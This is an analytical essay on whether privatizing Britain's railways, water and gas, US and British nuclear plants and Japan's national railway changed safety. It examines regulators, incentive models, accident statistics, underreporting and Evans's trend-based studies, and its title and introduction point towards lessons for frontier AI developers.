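# Safety after privatization of railways, utilities and nuclear plants, and what it implies for frontier AI

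## What was sold, and what a change of owner changes

Privatization is the sale of a state-owned enterprise to private owners. Britain sold its gas company in 1986, the English and Welsh water industry in 1989 and most of its railway in the mid-1990s. Japan broke up its national railway in 1987 as the first step towards selling it. In the United States, where private companies already owned most of the electricity industry, utilities parted with almost half the country's nuclear reactors between 1999 and 2007. The motives were mainly economic. Trains, gas mains and reactors can kill people when they fail, however, and *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) notes that changes made to railways for economic reasons can also affect safety.

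*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) reports that when American reactors were sold, some policymakers feared the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected better management to make the plants safer. People now have a similar argument about the companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To judge a claim that private owners, or public ones, run dangerous systems less safely, one first has to ask what a given sale changed, because sales seldom changed only the owner.

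### Four changes that tend to arrive together

Privatization in the strict sense moves an enterprise from the state to private owners. Divestiture is the sale of a plant by a price-regulated utility to another company, and in US nuclear power both parties were usually private. The seller had operated under cost-of-service regulation, in which a regulator sets prices to cover a utility's approved costs plus a return. The buyer was an independent power producer, which sells electricity at market prices with no guarantee of recovering its costs. Economic deregulation removes state control over prices and market entry but leaves safety rules in force. Separation splits one integrated operator into several organizations, such as a track owner, train operators and maintenance contractors.

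Each of these can happen without the others. Nearly all American railroads had always been private (Savage, 2003, *Deregulation and Safety*), so when Congress loosened control of their prices in 1976 and 1980, it deregulated the industry without privatizing it. In 1999 Ontario split up its provincial electricity company but kept the pieces in public hands (Benson, 2019, *Unbundling the Atom*). The British government sold British Gas to shareholders as a single company.

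More often, several changes happen together. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), written by Andrew Evans of Imperial College London, covers railways in six jurisdictions. In Britain and Australia, reformers combined privatization with separation and gave new train operators a right to use the track. If accidents then rise or fall, one cannot tell from the accident figures alone which change was responsible.

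The bundle also affects incentives. A private owner has a reason to cut costs only if it keeps some of the savings, and Benson points out that a private firm that remains a regulated monopoly may not keep any. In that respect, a private utility under cost-of-service regulation can be more like a state enterprise than a company selling in a market.

### Price regulators and safety regulators

"Deregulation" is a misleading word in this field because it nearly always refers to prices and market entry. An economic regulator controls what a company may charge. A safety regulator sets and enforces safety rules, and it normally stays in place when price controls end.

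American railroads had separate regulators for prices and safety. The Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887, had to approve any change in rail prices. The Federal Railroad Administration gained broad power to write safety rules only in 1970. It then divided track into six classes, each with a maximum speed and detailed engineering standards, and hired inspectors who could penalize railroads that fell short. Congress was freeing prices in the same decade that safety regulation grew much stricter, and Savage finds it hard to separate the effects of the two.

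Britain's state railway had largely policed itself, and the Railway Inspectorate, the public safety regulator, worked mainly by persuasion. Private operators needed an outside body to represent the public interest in safety. The Inspectorate also had many more companies to watch, with more turnover among them, and far more paperwork to examine. It had about 35 staff for most of the 1980s, 71 in March 1994 and about 200 in 2006. Serious accidents in the late 1980s account for part of the early growth, but the OECD report attributes most of the increase to restructuring, which is plausible. Any comparison of the railway before and after its sale therefore also reflects the change from light to heavy inspection.

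People disagree about whether one body should regulate both safety and economics. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision, wanted separate regulators because the two functions differ fundamentally and a separate safety regulator can devote itself to safety alone. The argument for combining them is that somebody eventually has to weigh the cost of a safety measure, and it may be better to do that within one body. The British government put rail safety and rail economics into a single office in 2006, to simplify administration rather than on principle. Even when the regulators are separate, their decisions interact, because a price regulator that holds down a company's income also limits what the company can readily spend on maintenance.

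### The cases

The table sets out what changed in each of the main cases.

| Case | Old owner | New owner | Price control | Structure | Safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese National Railways, 1987 | Japanese state | Six regional passenger companies and a freight company; share sales began in 1993 | Transport ministry approved fares before and after | Regional split; track and passenger trains stayed together | Transport ministry |
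| British Rail, from 1994 | British state | Railtrack (track and signals), private train operators, contractors | New rail regulator for track charges; caps on some fares | Separation of track, trains and maintenance | Railway Inspectorate, inside the Health and Safety Executive |
| English and Welsh water, 1989 | Ten public water authorities | Ten private companies | Price caps from a new regulator, Ofwat | Water and sewerage stayed together; control of river pollution moved to a public body | Drinking Water Inspectorate for tap water; National Rivers Authority for pollution |
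| British Gas, 1986 | British state | Shareholders of a single company | Price cap from a new regulator, Ofgas | No break-up at the sale | Health and Safety Executive |
| British Energy, 1996 | British state | Shareholders of British Energy | Wholesale market in England and Wales since 1990; none in Scotland | Newer reactors sold; oldest stayed with the state | Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, inside the Health and Safety Executive |
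| US reactors, 1999–2007 | Mostly private utilities | Independent power producers | From cost-of-service regulation to market prices | Generation split from the regulated wires business | Nuclear Regulatory Commission throughout |

No two rows show the same set of changes. British Rail changed in every column at roughly the same time, except that it kept the same safety regulator, which also grew. British Gas came closer to changing only its owner, but it became subject to a price cap at the same time. Studies of Japan's railways use 1987 as the privatization date, when the network was broken up and put on a commercial footing. The state still held all the shares then and began selling them six years later.

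British Energy looks at first like a rare chance to observe ownership by itself. The nuclear stations of England and Wales had been selling into a wholesale market since 1990 under a state company, so the sale of July 1996 came well after the market did. Unfortunately the government re-sorted the reactors at the same moment. Private shareholders got the advanced gas-cooled reactors and Britain's one pressurized water reactor, and the state kept the older Magnox stations. Benson regards this sorting by design as the main obstacle to a credible comparison between the reactors that went and those that stayed. (The stations later took another turn: in 2009 Électricité de France, which the French state controlled, bought them.)

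The American row needs the most care because later arguments about private ownership rely heavily on it. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) describes the shift of 48 of the 103 reactors in its study from regulated utilities to companies that sell power in competitive wholesale markets. Judging by the names in the paper's list of transactions, private utilities sold 46 of the 48, and the publicly owned Power Authority of New York sold the other two, FitzPatrick and Indian Point 3.

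On a count of the same list, 29 of the 48 reactors went to a company in the seller's group or to a successor of the same business. Commonwealth Edison's ten reactors in Illinois, for example, passed to its parent company, Exelon, and the three that Public Service Electric and Gas operated in New Jersey passed to its affiliate PSEG Power. The other 19 went to outside buyers such as Entergy and Dominion. All 48 reactors became exposed to market prices, and a minority also got new management from outside. The case is good evidence about the effects of those two changes, but it provides very little evidence about public versus private ownership, because almost none of the reactors were publicly owned to begin with.

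### How restructuring could make a system less safe

In the OECD report, Evans lists five ways privatization or economic deregulation might lower railway safety. Most apply to other hazardous industries with little change.

Separating track from trains can make responsibilities unclear. When one organization runs both, a common superior can settle disputes over who should deal with a hazard at the boundary between them. After separation there may be no such person, and each company can reasonably believe that the other is responsible.

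Information can get lost between organizations. A driver who feels a rough stretch of track may work for one company, the engineer who decides on repairs for another, and the repair crew for a contractor. The driver's warning then has to pass between companies twice before repairs begin, and it may lose detail or urgency each time.

Inexperienced companies can enter the industry, and Savage explains why they may spend too little on safety even if they mean well. Equipment and training have to be paid for immediately, while the benefit, a lower chance of a crash, is spread over many years. A new firm may have no idea what a crash would cost it. Its customers cannot easily observe how safe it is, so they will not quickly correct its mistake.

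Working practices can change under a new owner. Evans says little more than that such changes were likely, but they matter in a railway because elaborate controls had become part of how the old organization worked. Savage adds that the entry of non-union firms into American trucking could be expected to lower safety at work, and perhaps on the road, because unions tend to speak for older workers, who tolerate less risk.

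Finally, private owners can spend less on safety to increase their profit. Most people who object to a sale fear this. The incentive is probably strongest for a firm in financial trouble, which, as Savage notes, can cut maintenance and training now and use bankruptcy to shield itself from claims if a major accident follows.

Only this last route depends on the profit motive. Unclear responsibilities and lost information come from splitting up an industry, which a government can do while still owning it. Inexperienced operators come from opening the industry to new entrants, and working practices can change under any reorganization. Evidence that fragmentation caused an accident is therefore an argument against fragmentation, and blaming private ownership would take a further argument.

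*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models how the pursuit of profit can reduce quality. The manager of a facility such as a prison can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, and nobody can specify that quality fully in a contract. The best level of effort for society is where the marginal saving, minus the marginal damage, equals the marginal cost of effort: *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. A private owner can cut costs without the government's approval and continues until *c′(e) = 1*, because the damage falls on somebody else. A public employee needs approval for any change and keeps only part of the gain, so does too little of both cost cutting and quality improvement. In the model, costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower. Public ownership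 has the clearest advantage where cost cutting destroys nearly as much value as it saves and private managers are not much better at improving quality. Safety is an obvious candidate for the quality that contracts miss. Safety rules cover some of it, but Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract, so the model gives less reason to worry about private ownership as the rules become more complete and inspectors become better able to enforce them.

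### How it could make a system safer

The opposite argument is that corporations would work hard to avoid expensive plant shutdowns, a claim Hausman reports in the 2011 version of her paper. If the faults that shut a plant also endanger people, an owner who loses revenue during a shutdown will maintain the plant better, and safety will improve as a by-product.

Davis and Wolfram consider a typical two-reactor, 2,000-megawatt plant that earns $120,000 for each hour of full operation at a wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Raising the share of the year in which the plant runs from 80 to 85 percent adds about $52 million to annual revenue. Nearly all of this is profit, since fuel costs only about $7 per megawatt-hour and the plant pays its staff whether it runs or not. Under cost-of-service regulation, an hour offline costs the utility very little, because it runs a more expensive plant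 instead and the regulator adjusts customers' rates to cover the difference. The regulator could refuse but rarely does, partly because bad luck and bad management are hard to tell apart and partly because no utility commission wants to seem to be pressing a reactor operator to take risks.

That reluctance points to a weakness in the argument. A company that loses $120,000 an hour during a shutdown has a reason to prevent breakdowns, but also to put off repairs that require a shutdown. Some dangerous faults also do not interrupt production. A defective backup pump does not reduce a reactor's output until the plant needs the pump, unless a safety regulator finds the defect and orders the plant to stop.

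The effect on safety therefore depends heavily on the regulator's power to keep a plant closed. Between 1996 and 1998, ten American reactors stood idle for a year or more after Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors had identified dozens of problems at several sites. This was embarrassing for a utility with regulated prices, but its customers might pay most of the cost, whereas an independent power producer would have faced financial disaster. Market exposure can thus give an owner more reason to fear a strict safety regulator. It does much less for safety where the regulator is weak, or where the company can keep selling to most of its customers while the hazard persists, as with a leaking gas main.

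Moving a plant from regulated to market prices gives its owner a stronger motive both to spend less on it and to keep it running. Davis and Wolfram treat the effect on output as clear in theory but the effect on safety as ambiguous, because the latter depends on whether the work that keeps a reactor running also keeps it safe.

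## Choosing a safety measure and a comparison

Theory does not settle whether a sale makes a hazardous system safer, so the answer has to come from records of what happened afterwards. That answer can depend on what researchers count and on what they compare the count with.

### What to count

People worry most about disasters that kill many people at once, but these are too rare to analyse. Researchers therefore study more common events, which provide more data but are less closely linked to disasters. One type is the precursor event, a harmless or minor failure that could have led to a serious accident. On railways, the usual example is a signal passed at danger, when a train passes a red signal without permission.

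The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's combined rail regulator, publishes counts every year. The figures in the table come from ORR's *Rail safety April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) and cover the main line network.

| Measure | What it captures | Count, April 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | The harm itself | 12, plus 17 trespassers and 293 suicides |
| Fatal train accidents | Collisions and derailments that killed somebody | 1 |
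| All train accidents | Also those that hurt nobody | 432, of which 23 were potentially high-risk |
| Precursor events | Failures that could have led to an accident | 305 signals passed at danger |
| Enforcement actions | Faults that inspectors found and acted on | No natural rate; depends on inspection |
| Maintenance records | The condition of equipment and the work done on it | Continuous |

Deaths are hard to hide, but the number of deaths depends heavily on luck. According to the OECD report, fatal train accidents in Britain between 1967 and 2003 killed four people on average, but three of them killed more than 30 each. A decade that includes one of those three looks bad however well managers ran the railway. Counting fatal accidents instead of deaths removes most of the effect of how many people happened to be aboard, but leaves very few events to analyse.

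Death counts can also change when officials reclassify deaths. Britain used to record a death on the track as a suicide only if a coroner had ruled it one, and otherwise counted the person as a trespasser. In the 2000s RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, began classifying suspected suicides as suicides without waiting for a coroner. The two groups together still came to about 260 deaths a year, but Evans calculates that the trespassers' share fell from 49 percent to about 18 percent. Recorded accidental deaths of trespassers therefore fell by more than 60 percent in the years after privatization because of the reclassification, not because of anything the railway did.

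The count of all train accidents mixes serious events with trivial ones. The 432 accidents in 2024–25 were more than double the previous year's total, largely because more trains hit animals and loose objects. ORR separately counts the accidents most likely to injure people, but even this count varies by source. For 2024–25, ORR reports 23 and RSSB reports 20.

Precursors are worth measuring because, as the Rail Accident Investigation Branch warns in its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a string of near misses will ultimately lead to an accident. But a precursor is a reliable guide only while it remains equally likely to lead to an accident, and a new safety device can change that likelihood. RSSB recorded 6 percent more signals passed at danger in 2024–25, while its estimate of the risk from them was 52 percent of the 2006 level. The count alone would suggest that the railway was getting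 worse, but most British trains now brake automatically if they pass a protected red signal, so a driver's mistake is much less likely to end in a collision.

Enforcement actions tend to rise with the number of inspectors. Britain's Railway Inspectorate grew so much around privatization that a rise in enforcement would be poor evidence that the railway had deteriorated. Enforcement can also come after the harm. After a freight train derailed at Audenshaw in September 2024, ORR investigated, found shortcomings in track maintenance and only then took enforcement action.

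Maintenance records come closest to showing decay before anyone is hurt. But a fall in maintenance spending may mean either neglect or a cheaper way of doing the same work. Records can also make the track look better maintained than it is. Richard Hines, Britain's chief inspector of railways, complains in the *Chief Inspector's review* for 2025–26 that companies' checks too often show that arrangements "exist on paper", with little evidence that anyone carries them out.

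Any safety measure has to account for traffic. Injuries to passengers and the public rose by 8 percent in 2024–25, but passenger journeys rose by 7 percent, so the risk per journey hardly changed.

### When more reports are good news

In April 2010 the regulator noticed that Network Rail, a company without shareholders that had taken over Britain's track from Railtrack, was reporting about as many major injuries as lost-time injuries. Employers had to report both kinds. Major injuries included broken bones, while lost-time injuries were milder ones that kept somebody off work for more than three days and should be two or three times as common.

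RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimates that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries went unreported over five years. That was 37 to 42 percent of the likely total in the two divisions where underreporting occurred. To improve safety, managers had introduced numerical injury targets, ranked units in league tables and written injury rates into contracts. Some staff and contractors became afraid to report accidents. Directors believed that the falling accident rate reflected better equipment and working practices, and RSSB found no evidence that they had manipulated the figures. It did not think bonuses had been a significant cause of the underreporting.

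RailUK noted in 2011 that Network Rail reported more minor injuries after the regulator intervened, while the safety of railway workers continued to improve. The number of reports depends on both how often things go wrong and how willing people are to report them. The transport researcher Rune Elvik points out in *Economic deregulation and transport safety* (2006) that a large number of incident reports may reflect a high concern for safety. According to RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture*, Gareth Llewellyn of Network Rail reasoned the same way when he compared his company's 1,200 close-call reports for 2011 with about 35,000 a year at Shell. The two companies are too different for the ratio to mean much, but he was right not to be reassured by the small number.

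This is a serious problem for anyone judging a sale's effect on safety, because a new owner often brings new targets and contractors. The regulator's method offers a partial check. Serious injuries are harder to conceal than minor ones, so if recorded minor injuries fall and serious ones do not, reporting has probably changed.

### Why countries' accident rates do not compare

Comparing a country that has private railways with one that has public railways can mislead, because their death rates may differ for reasons unrelated to ownership. In the 2000s, for example, 328 people died per billion train-kilometres on American railways and 52 on British ones, excluding trespassers and suicides. The rates for passengers and staff together were almost the same, at about 28 and 26, and nearly all of the gap came from level crossings. Evans finds that the United States had almost three times as many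 crossings per kilometre of route, and that each was about as dangerous as a British one.

Countries also define trespassers and major injuries differently, and some record an accident that hurts no one only if the damage exceeds a set sum, whose real value falls with inflation. European railways now share some definitions, and ORR's *Common safety indicators, 2024* (2026) uses them to compare Britain with other countries. Shared definitions make the records easier to compare, but the railways themselves still differ. To judge a restructuring, it is safer to follow one country through time under one set of definitions, as the OECD report recommends.

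### What to compare the count with

The comparison has to represent the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to safety if ownership had not changed. Nobody can observe that, so every research design relies on an assumption about it.

Trend extrapolation extends the accident trend from before the change into the years after it. Evans assumes that accidents happen at random, with an average in year *t* of *λₜ = α kₜ exp(βt)*, where *kₜ* is the number of train-kilometres run that year, *α* sets the general level and *β* is the yearly rate of change. He estimates *α* and *β* from the years before privatization, uses the formula to predict the number of accidents in the years after it, and compares that prediction with the actual number.

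The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which can be a demanding standard. A decline of 5 percent a year for twenty years cuts annual accidents by 64 percent, and a state railway might have run out of easy improvements long before then. The result is less trustworthy if the trend was already changing before the sale, if it depends on the year in which the data start, or if an unrelated safety measure arrived at about the same time. In Britain, one such measure was automatic braking at red signals. Signals passed at danger caused about four fatal accidents a decade until the end of the 1990s, and none between 1999 and the OECD report of 2010. The report credits the braking system, not privatization.

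Difference-in-differences compares the change at sold plants with the change at unsold ones over the same period. Suppose yearly breakdowns fall from 10 to 6 at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the unsold ones. Better technology or stricter rules may explain the drop of two at the unsold plants, so the method attributes only two of the drop of four at the sold plants to the sale. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out, which is a large advantage over extending a trend.

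This design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sale. If they were already diverging before it, that assumption is probably false. It also fails if owners chose which plants to sell for reasons connected with the plants' future safety, or if managers of unsold plants changed their practices because they expected their plants to be sold next. Hausman could use this design on American reactors because many stayed with regulated utilities. The British sale sorted reactors by type, so it left no such control group.

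An inquiry into a single accident can identify causes that an accident rate cannot, such as a warning that went astray between two companies or a repair that somebody put off. But to conclude that a sale made the whole system less safe, one must assume that this accident would not have happened under the old owner and that no other accident would have happened in its place.

Christian Wolmar's *Broken Rails* (2001) argues that the fatal British accidents at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 and Hatfield in 2000 would not have happened under British Rail. In the OECD report, Evans accepts that this is plausible, though impossible to prove, but objects to inferring from it that privatization made the railway less safe. Nobody learns of the accidents that a change prevented, so accounts of particular accidents are biased towards the view that the change was for the worse. The inference looks especially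 weak if investigators find that the same fault existed before the sale or in systems that were never sold.

### How much a small count can show

Suppose that, based on past experience, we expect 10 accidents in the decade after a sale, close to the 10.8 fatal train accidents that Evans's trend predicts for Britain. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Chance alone then produces 15 or more accidents about 8 percent of the time, and 16 or more about 4.9 percent of the time. A one-sided test for deterioration at the usual 5 percent level therefore cannot reject "no change" with fewer than 16 accidents.

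If the sale doubles the true rate, to an average of 20 a decade, the count reaches 16 about 84 percent of the time. If the sale raises the rate by half, to 15, the count reaches 16 only about 43 percent of the time, so researchers would more often than not report no significant change in a railway that had become 50 percent more dangerous. Real studies detect such increases somewhat less often, because the expected number is itself an estimate.

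A change in safety is much easier to detect with more common events. If 100 events are expected, the test rejects "no change" at 118 or more, and it would detect a 50 percent rise more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers who use precursors gain this statistical power but accept a greater risk of biased reporting.

If a record shows no events in *n* years, the rule of three says one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* a year. This is because, at a yearly rate *λ*, the chance of no events in *n* years is *exp(−λn)*, which falls to 5 percent when *λn* is about 3. Britain's railway once went 13 years without a fatal train accident. By the rule, that record was still compatible with about one fatal accident every four years, and RSSB is right that it gave no grounds for complacency. The run ended with a derailment at Carmont in 2020. A fatal collision followed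 at Talerddig in 2024, and ORR (2026) reports another at Elstow, near Bedford.

By this rule, it takes 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one a century. Pooling data from many plants helps less than it seems to. A hundred reactors running for three years without an accident also provide 300 reactor-years, but the upper limit is then one accident per hundred reactor-years, or one a year for a fleet of that size.

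When catastrophes are rare, a few decades of records barely distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. A system that averages one catastrophe a century has a 74 percent chance of having none in the 30 years after a sale. If the sale doubles that rate, the chance is still 55 percent. A single catastrophe in those years would also be weak evidence that the sale had made the system more dangerous, since even at the original rate there is a 26 percent chance of at least one. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from precursors, inspections and the causes of individual failures, though these are imperfect too.

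### What the reviews found

Elvik found 25 studies that estimated the effect of economic deregulation on transport safety. Eleven dealt with roads, 10 with aviation, two with shifts of traffic between modes of transport and two with rail. Eighteen were about the United States. According to the OECD report, he concluded that deregulation did not appear to have harmed transport safety. Rail safety had improved after deregulation, but because he had only two observational studies, Elvik regarded this as a statistical association and not necessarily an effect. Most of the 25 studies assumed that past trends would have continued without deregulation. Safety rules had usually stayed in force, so his conclusion does not support relaxing them.

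In *Profits before people*, Egan, Petticrew and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of privatization itself, in any industry. They looked for experimental or quasi-experimental studies, in any language, from any OECD country since 1945. Their search found 13,532 possibly relevant titles but only 11 usable studies, ten from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal. Four covered buses or rail. Of the other seven, only the work on gas and electricity considered danger to the public, and the rest looked at employees.

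Egan and colleagues found no robust evidence that privatization had raised injury rates among employees or customers. The most robust study did find more stress-related illness among employees after a privatization that involved job cuts. Egan and colleagues also wrote that much of the debate had taken place in an "empirical void". The eleven studies showed no clear harm, but they don't establish that there was none, because they were very different from one another and a moderate increase in accidents is easy to miss.

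Reviewers disagree about this review's quality. A 2009 appraisal in *Clinical Governance* called it well conducted. In *Going upstream* (2019), Naik, Baker and colleagues examined 62 reviews of economic influences on health and rated this one low quality. They rated all seven reviews in the category that included privatization low or critically low. They also concluded that privatizing utilities probably increases health inequalities, which is a different outcome from accidents.

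*The effect of health-care privatisation on the quality of care* (Goodair and Reeves, 2024), a later review, included only studies that followed services over time and had a meaningful comparison group, and it found very few. Hospitals that passed from public to private ownership tended to become more profitable, mainly by selecting their patients and reducing staff, and increases in privatization often went with worse health outcomes. These results fit the model of Hart and colleagues, but railways cannot choose their passengers the way hospitals can choose patients.

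*Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters* (Beck and Watterson, 2022) is the most direct challenge to Egan and colleagues. Beck and Watterson prefer national disaster totals to studies of single industries, and they counted technological disasters that killed at least ten people. The United Kingdom had 10 in the nine years before 1979 (1.11 a year) and 27 between 1979 and 1997, the years of Conservative privatization (1.42 a year). Chance could easily produce that rise (*p* = 0.62). But deaths, excluding those in air accidents, rose from 31 to 40 a year, an increase that was highly significant in their test.

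That test is unsuited to deaths because it treats each one as independent, and disasters kill people in groups. Beck and Watterson's list of notable disasters includes the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* (193 deaths), the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform (167) and the sinking of the pleasure boat *Marchioness* (51). Those three would account for more than half of the 763 deaths in the privatization period, and Beck and Watterson note that the companies involved were private rather than privatized.

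The comparison has problems too. Britain compares badly with Germany, which had 12 disasters in the same years, but France had 26. The privatization period also includes the 1988 Clapham Junction collision, which killed 35 people while the state still owned British Rail. Most of the privatized companies remained private after 1997, yet the United Kingdom had only four disasters between 1998 and 2007, the lowest British rate in the study. That is hard to explain if private ownership caused the earlier disasters. The upheaval of being sold might have made companies temporarily less safe, but national totals cannot show whether it did, because they do not separate privatized companies from all others.

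## Comparing with the past trend: railways in Britain, Japan and the United States

Andrew Evans avoided the problem with national totals by following a single railway through its sale in each of two countries. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans 2007) examined safety after the government began splitting British Rail into about 100 organizations in April 1994. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Japan* (Evans 2010) applied the same method to the end of Japanese National Railways in 1987.

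### What the old trends predicted

In Evans's formula, *λₜ = α kₜ exp(βt)*, the expected number of accidents (*λₜ*) is proportional to train-kilometres (*kₜ*), and the risk per train-kilometre changes by the same percentage every year. If *β* is −0.05, that risk falls by about 5 percent a year and halves in about 14 years. The time trend represents the combined effect of new signals, stronger carriages and better management, which Evans does not measure separately.

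He estimated *α* and *β* by Poisson regression, which finds the values that make the recorded yearly counts most probable if accidents happen independently. The years before privatization were mostly 1967 to 1993 for Britain and 1971 to 1986 for Japan. He extended each curve using the traffic the railway actually carried in later years.

| Type of accident | Yearly trend before | Observed after | Expected after | Difference (standard error) | Significant? |
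|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns, 1994–2003 | −5.0% | 9 | 10.8 | −1.8 (5.0) | No |
| Britain: fatal collisions of trains with road vehicles, 1994–2003 | −1.5% | 28 | 43.5 | −15.5 (11.4) | No |
| Britain: fatal personal accidents, 1994–2003 | −3.6% | 209 | 319 | −110 (26) | Yes |
| Britain: significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal, 1994–2003 | −4.3% | 915 | 1,146 | −231 (55) | Yes |
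| Japan: all train accidents, 1987–2006 | −5.0% | 331 | 452 | −121 (70) | No |

All five counts were below the old trend, but only two of the differences are significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that they are at least about twice their standard error. One is for personal accidents (such as a train striking somebody or a passenger falling from a train), which were 34 percent below expectation. Evans left trespassers out of this count, so the later reclassification of suicides does not explain the fall. The other is for significant train accidents, which were 20 percent below expectation, although that series also includes metros, which were never part of British Rail.

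Evans argues that the figures are strong evidence that privatization did not make the railway more dangerous. That seems right for the two common types of accident. He does not credit privatization with either improvement, since something else may have caused them.

### How little nine accidents can show

When people argued about privatization, they had fatal train accidents in mind, and the evidence on those is much weaker. A count of 9 is compatible with a true average from about 4 to 17, at 95 percent confidence. Since 17 is more than 50 percent above the expected 10.8, we can't rule out a rise of about half in the accident rate.

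The expected figure is uncertain too. British Rail had 71 fatal train accidents in 27 years, from which Evans estimates that the rate was falling by 5.0 percent a year, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The true decline could easily have been 2 percent a year or 8. That difference compounds over a decade, so the expected figure of 10.8 has a standard error of 4.0. Combining the two sources of error gives a rough 95 percent range for the accident rate of 0.3 to 2.2 times what the old trend implied, so the data do not rule out a rate twice the trend.

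In the OECD report, Evans calls the results strong evidence against a rise in "any class of accident". That is too strong for fatal train accidents. The best estimate is slightly favourable, but its margin of error is so wide that the results are only weak evidence against the view that privatization raised the risk of a crash by half.

### More deaths from fewer accidents

However, train collisions, derailments and overruns killed 59 people between 1994 and 2003, more than the expected 39.6. Evans calculated the expected figure by multiplying the 10.8 expected accidents by British Rail's average of about 3.7 deaths per accident.

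Nearly all of the excess comes from the collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London on 5 October 1999, when a local train passed a red signal and collided with an express, killing 31 people. The other eight accidents killed 28 people, or 3.5 each, which is very close to British Rail's average. The second-best-known collision of the period, at Southall in September 1997, killed seven people on a train with a defective warning system, according to the timeline in Bring Back British Rail's *Rail Privatisation*, a campaign page for public ownership.

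The number of deaths varies widely between accidents. Of the 81 accidents since 1967 in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020), 54 killed one or two people, while the worst three account for more than a third of the deaths. The excess of 19.4 deaths has a standard error of 28.9, so chance could easily explain it.

Evans grants that Christian Wolmar may be right that the Ladbroke Grove collision would not have happened under British Rail. But Evans sees no reason to think that privatization made the collision so deadly, because British Rail would have been running the same types of train.

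### Would British Rail have improved faster?

Wolmar also objects to using the past trend as the comparison. In BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007), he argued that nobody can prove whether British Rail's improvement would have sped up or slowed down without privatization. He thought it might well have sped up, because technology was improving and the public wanted more money spent on safety.

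Nobody can prove that British Rail would have improved faster than its past trend, but one can calculate how much faster it would have had to improve to match the record after privatization. For fatal train accidents, the yearly decline would only have had to steepen in 1994 from 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent for the expected number to equal the actual number, 9. For personal accidents, it would have had to steepen from 3.6 percent to about 13 percent and stay there for nine years. Wolmar's objection therefore seriously weakens the comparison for train accidents, which was already the weaker one, but has little effect on the comparison for personal accidents.

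British Rail's history gives his side limited support. It had 25 fatal train accidents in 1967–71, 14 in 1972–76 and 10 in 1977–81. Progress then stalled, with 11 in 1982–86 and 10 in 1987–91, on roughly constant traffic. There was only one in 1992 and 1993 together, which might have been the start of an improvement or just luck. A trend fitted only to the late 1970s and the 1980s would have been nearly flat, and the private railway would have looked better against it than against the trend Evans used.

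Evans told the BBC that train operators had become more conscious of safety than British Rail's divisions would have been, because they were now legally responsible for it, whereas safety had once been more of a headquarters function. This was his impression, and the accident counts cannot confirm it. BBC News also reported his estimate that about 150 people were alive who would have died had the old trends continued. The three types of fatal accident in his published results give a smaller net figure of about 118, and almost all of those people would have died in personal accidents rather than train crashes.

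### New brakes and a short decade

Another difficulty is that Britain began fitting its trains and track with automatic braking at red signals during the period Evans studied. Full automatic train protection across the network proved too expensive, according to ORR. After the Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes, a joint inquiry recommended a cheaper stopgap, the Train Protection and Warning System, which regulations of 1999 had already made compulsory. It is less capable than full protection. According to the London Review of Books' *Delays that Kill*, it could not safely stop a train travelling faster than about 75 miles an hour, so it would probably have prevented Ladbroke Grove but not Southall.

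This braking system cannot be the whole explanation for why the private railway kept up with the old trend, because accidents that no such system could prevent also fell. Evans classifies fatal train accidents by whether full train protection could have prevented them. Those that even full protection could not have prevented, such as derailments on broken track, fell from ten in 1987–96 to two in 1997–2006, while those it could have prevented fell from six to two. The braking system has even less to do with personal accidents, since stopping trains at red signals does not protect a person who falls from a platform.

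The old state railway might also have installed the new brakes, since a safety regulation would have bound British Rail as much as it bound its successors. The privatized railway should therefore be compared with a British Rail that had the same equipment. A trend drawn from earlier decades accounts for this equipment only to the extent that those decades had innovations of similar value.

The shortness of the period is harder to answer. Track, bridges and signals wear out over decades, so an owner could neglect them for several years before accidents increased. Evans mainly responds by looking at common accidents as well as rare ones, because 915 events in nine years are much stronger evidence than 9 events in ten years. This addresses the problem of small numbers but not slow decay, which only a longer record or a close inspection of the track could reveal.

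The period is shorter still if only private ownership counts. Pollitt and Smith (2001) describe a transfer that began in 1994, when British Rail was still in government hands, and was complete only by 1997. In Evans's yearly figures, five of the nine fatal accidents happened in 1994–96, during the transfer, and four in the seven years after it. His trend would imply roughly three or four in the first period and seven in the second. Chance alone would produce five or more accidents in those first three years about a quarter of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence that the reorganization was dangerous and the private railway that followed was safe.

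### Japan: a better average and a terrible accident

Japan's figures cover every collision, derailment and train fire, whether or not anybody was hurt, and continue for 20 years after the break-up. With 331 accidents, the margin of error is much narrower than for Britain's nine. The difference from the old trend is not statistically significant, so Evans claims no improvement. But the 95 percent range runs from about 260 fewer accidents than expected to about 16 more, which makes a substantial rise unlikely.

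Evans also fitted several versions of the model to all 36 years to test whether anything changed in 1987. A single downward trend of 6.5 percent a year fitted well. Allowing the accident rate to jump at the break-up gave an estimated drop of 18 percent, with a standard error of 10, but did not improve the fit significantly. Also allowing the trend to change gave a yearly decline of 5.0 percent before the break-up and 6.7 percent after, again without a significant improvement. The accidents varied more from year to year than a Poisson distribution predicts, but a model with more scatter gave practically the same results.

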